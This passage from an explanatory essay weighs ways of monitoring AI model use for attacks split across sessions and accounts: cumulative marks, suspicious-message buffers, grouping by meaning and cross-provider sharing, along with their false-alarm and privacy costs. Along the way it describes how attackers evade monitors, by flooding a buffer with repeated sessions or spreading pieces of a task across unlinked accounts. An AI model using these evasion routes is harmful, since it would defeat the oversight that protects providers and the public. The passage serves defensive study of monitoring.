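The symbol ∨ means "or", so a component stays marked once any session has supplied it. Magnet raises a flag when the user has collected a set share of the components of any one attack. Repeated or harmless sessions don't change the marks, so an attacker can't use them to push anything out of memory.

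On 336 test cases, Magnet caught 75.0% of the attacks. A monitor that judged each session alone caught 44.6%, and one that kept a buffer of the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%. Magnet's three-point lead over the buffer could easily be chance. The difference was clearer when the researchers filled the history with 25 copies of one attack session. Magnet's catch rate fell from 73% to 66%, while the buffer's fell from 59% to 43% because the copies crowded out everything else.

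Magnet can find only attacks that experts have listed. Its marks also never expire, so, as with any running total, a chemistry teacher who uses the service for years may slowly collect marks for most of a dangerous list.

### False alarms and stored histories

False alarms also build up within a single long session. If a monitor wrongly flags a harmless step with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

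1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4%, a harmless session of 200 checked steps would have a 55% chance of being interrupted. To reduce that chance to 1%, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about one step in 20,000. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true chance of an interruption is lower than 55%, but a threshold that suits short sessions will still be too sensitive for long ones. Raising the threshold lets more of an attack happen before the monitor raises an alarm.

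A monitor that rereads everything at each message also needs much more compute as the run gets longer. Over 72 messages of equal length, it would read the equivalent of 2,628 messages, compared with 72 if it read each message once. Judging only when the agent acts, or keeping only a short memory, reduces the amount it reads.

The loss of privacy is harder to measure. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". With most of the models they tested, monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of the runs in which the agent refused at what would have been its first harmful step. A company may want a record of such requests, but it would be sending conversations to human reviewers after the agent had already prevented the harm.

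How much a monitor intrudes on users' privacy depends largely on what it stores. A buffer of someone's thirty most suspicious prompts holds far less text than a full history, but those prompts are probably more embarrassing than thirty chosen at random. Magnet needs to store only a row of marks. But if it wrongly flags a user for collecting four of five components, the user can't dispute that without the original conversations, so the company has a reason to keep those too.

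The invoice firm can catch the eight payments with running totals, which don't intrude on anyone's privacy. For anything subtler, Pramod and colleagues suggest watching the orchestrator's transcript, because it contains every request the orchestrator sends to the other agents. The firm can do this without reading anyone's private conversations, as long as staff use the agents only for work.

### Pieces in different accounts

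A model's provider has no such transcript when an attacker splits the task elsewhere and sends the pieces from several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for this case:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system places the request in a group with earlier requests of similar meaning, whoever sent them.
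3. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has gathered enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the worst of them together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

Few requests reach the last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the grouping monitor caught 66% of attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, with each flagging about 1.5% of harmless conversations. The grouping monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of it. It also helped against ordinary attempts to trick a model, because attackers reuse the same wording across accounts.

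"Caught" here means the monitor refused at least one harmful request, so an attacker might still have got the other pieces. The advantage also shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

Grouping requests by meaning can't show who sent them. Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) that request records alone can't show whether accounts with no visible connection are pooling their answers. The provider needs other evidence, such as a shared payment card, a shared device or a verified identity. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that each new account takes an attacker time and money, and that constantly switching accounts can itself look unusual. But strict identity checks would also shut out honest people who lack the right documents or have good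 reason to stay anonymous.

Requests from a verified account may not come from its owner. In one case in Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals stole a customer's API key, the credential that charges a program's requests to the customer's account, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A monitor that kept a checklist for each account would have attributed the attacks to the customer whose key was stolen.

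### Sharing signals between providers

Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the part of the espionage campaign that used Claude, and every provider is similarly limited to seeing the use of its own models. An attacker banned by one company can also move to another. Isak and Dressman cite reports of malware campaigns whose operators used several accounts, sessions or kinds of model.

Anthropic has called for more sharing of threat information across the industry, and says it passes intelligence to authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Sharing can be useful without revealing any conversations. If one company confirms an attack and passes on the address of the server behind it, another may find that requests it had thought harmless came from the same server.

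The objections grow with the amount of information shared. If a company passed on every flag from a monitor like the 2025 buffer, at settings where fewer than one flag in five is correct, most of the people it reported would be innocent. They could lose access to several services at once because of one company's mistake. The owner of a stolen API key could end up on the same list. Pooling whole histories would raise stronger objections, because it would show each company its rivals' customers and create a store of private conversations that thieves and governments would want. The pool would still lack any work done on a privately run open-weight model.

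It therefore seems sensible for companies to share what their investigators have confirmed, but not raw suspicion scores. People named in a shared warning should be able to challenge it, and the warning should expire. But this works only after one company has noticed something. If each company sees only a few harmless-looking pieces of a harmful task, none will have anything to confirm, and only a much more intrusive search across companies could connect the pieces. A suspected biological weapon might justify such a search, but invoice fraud would not.
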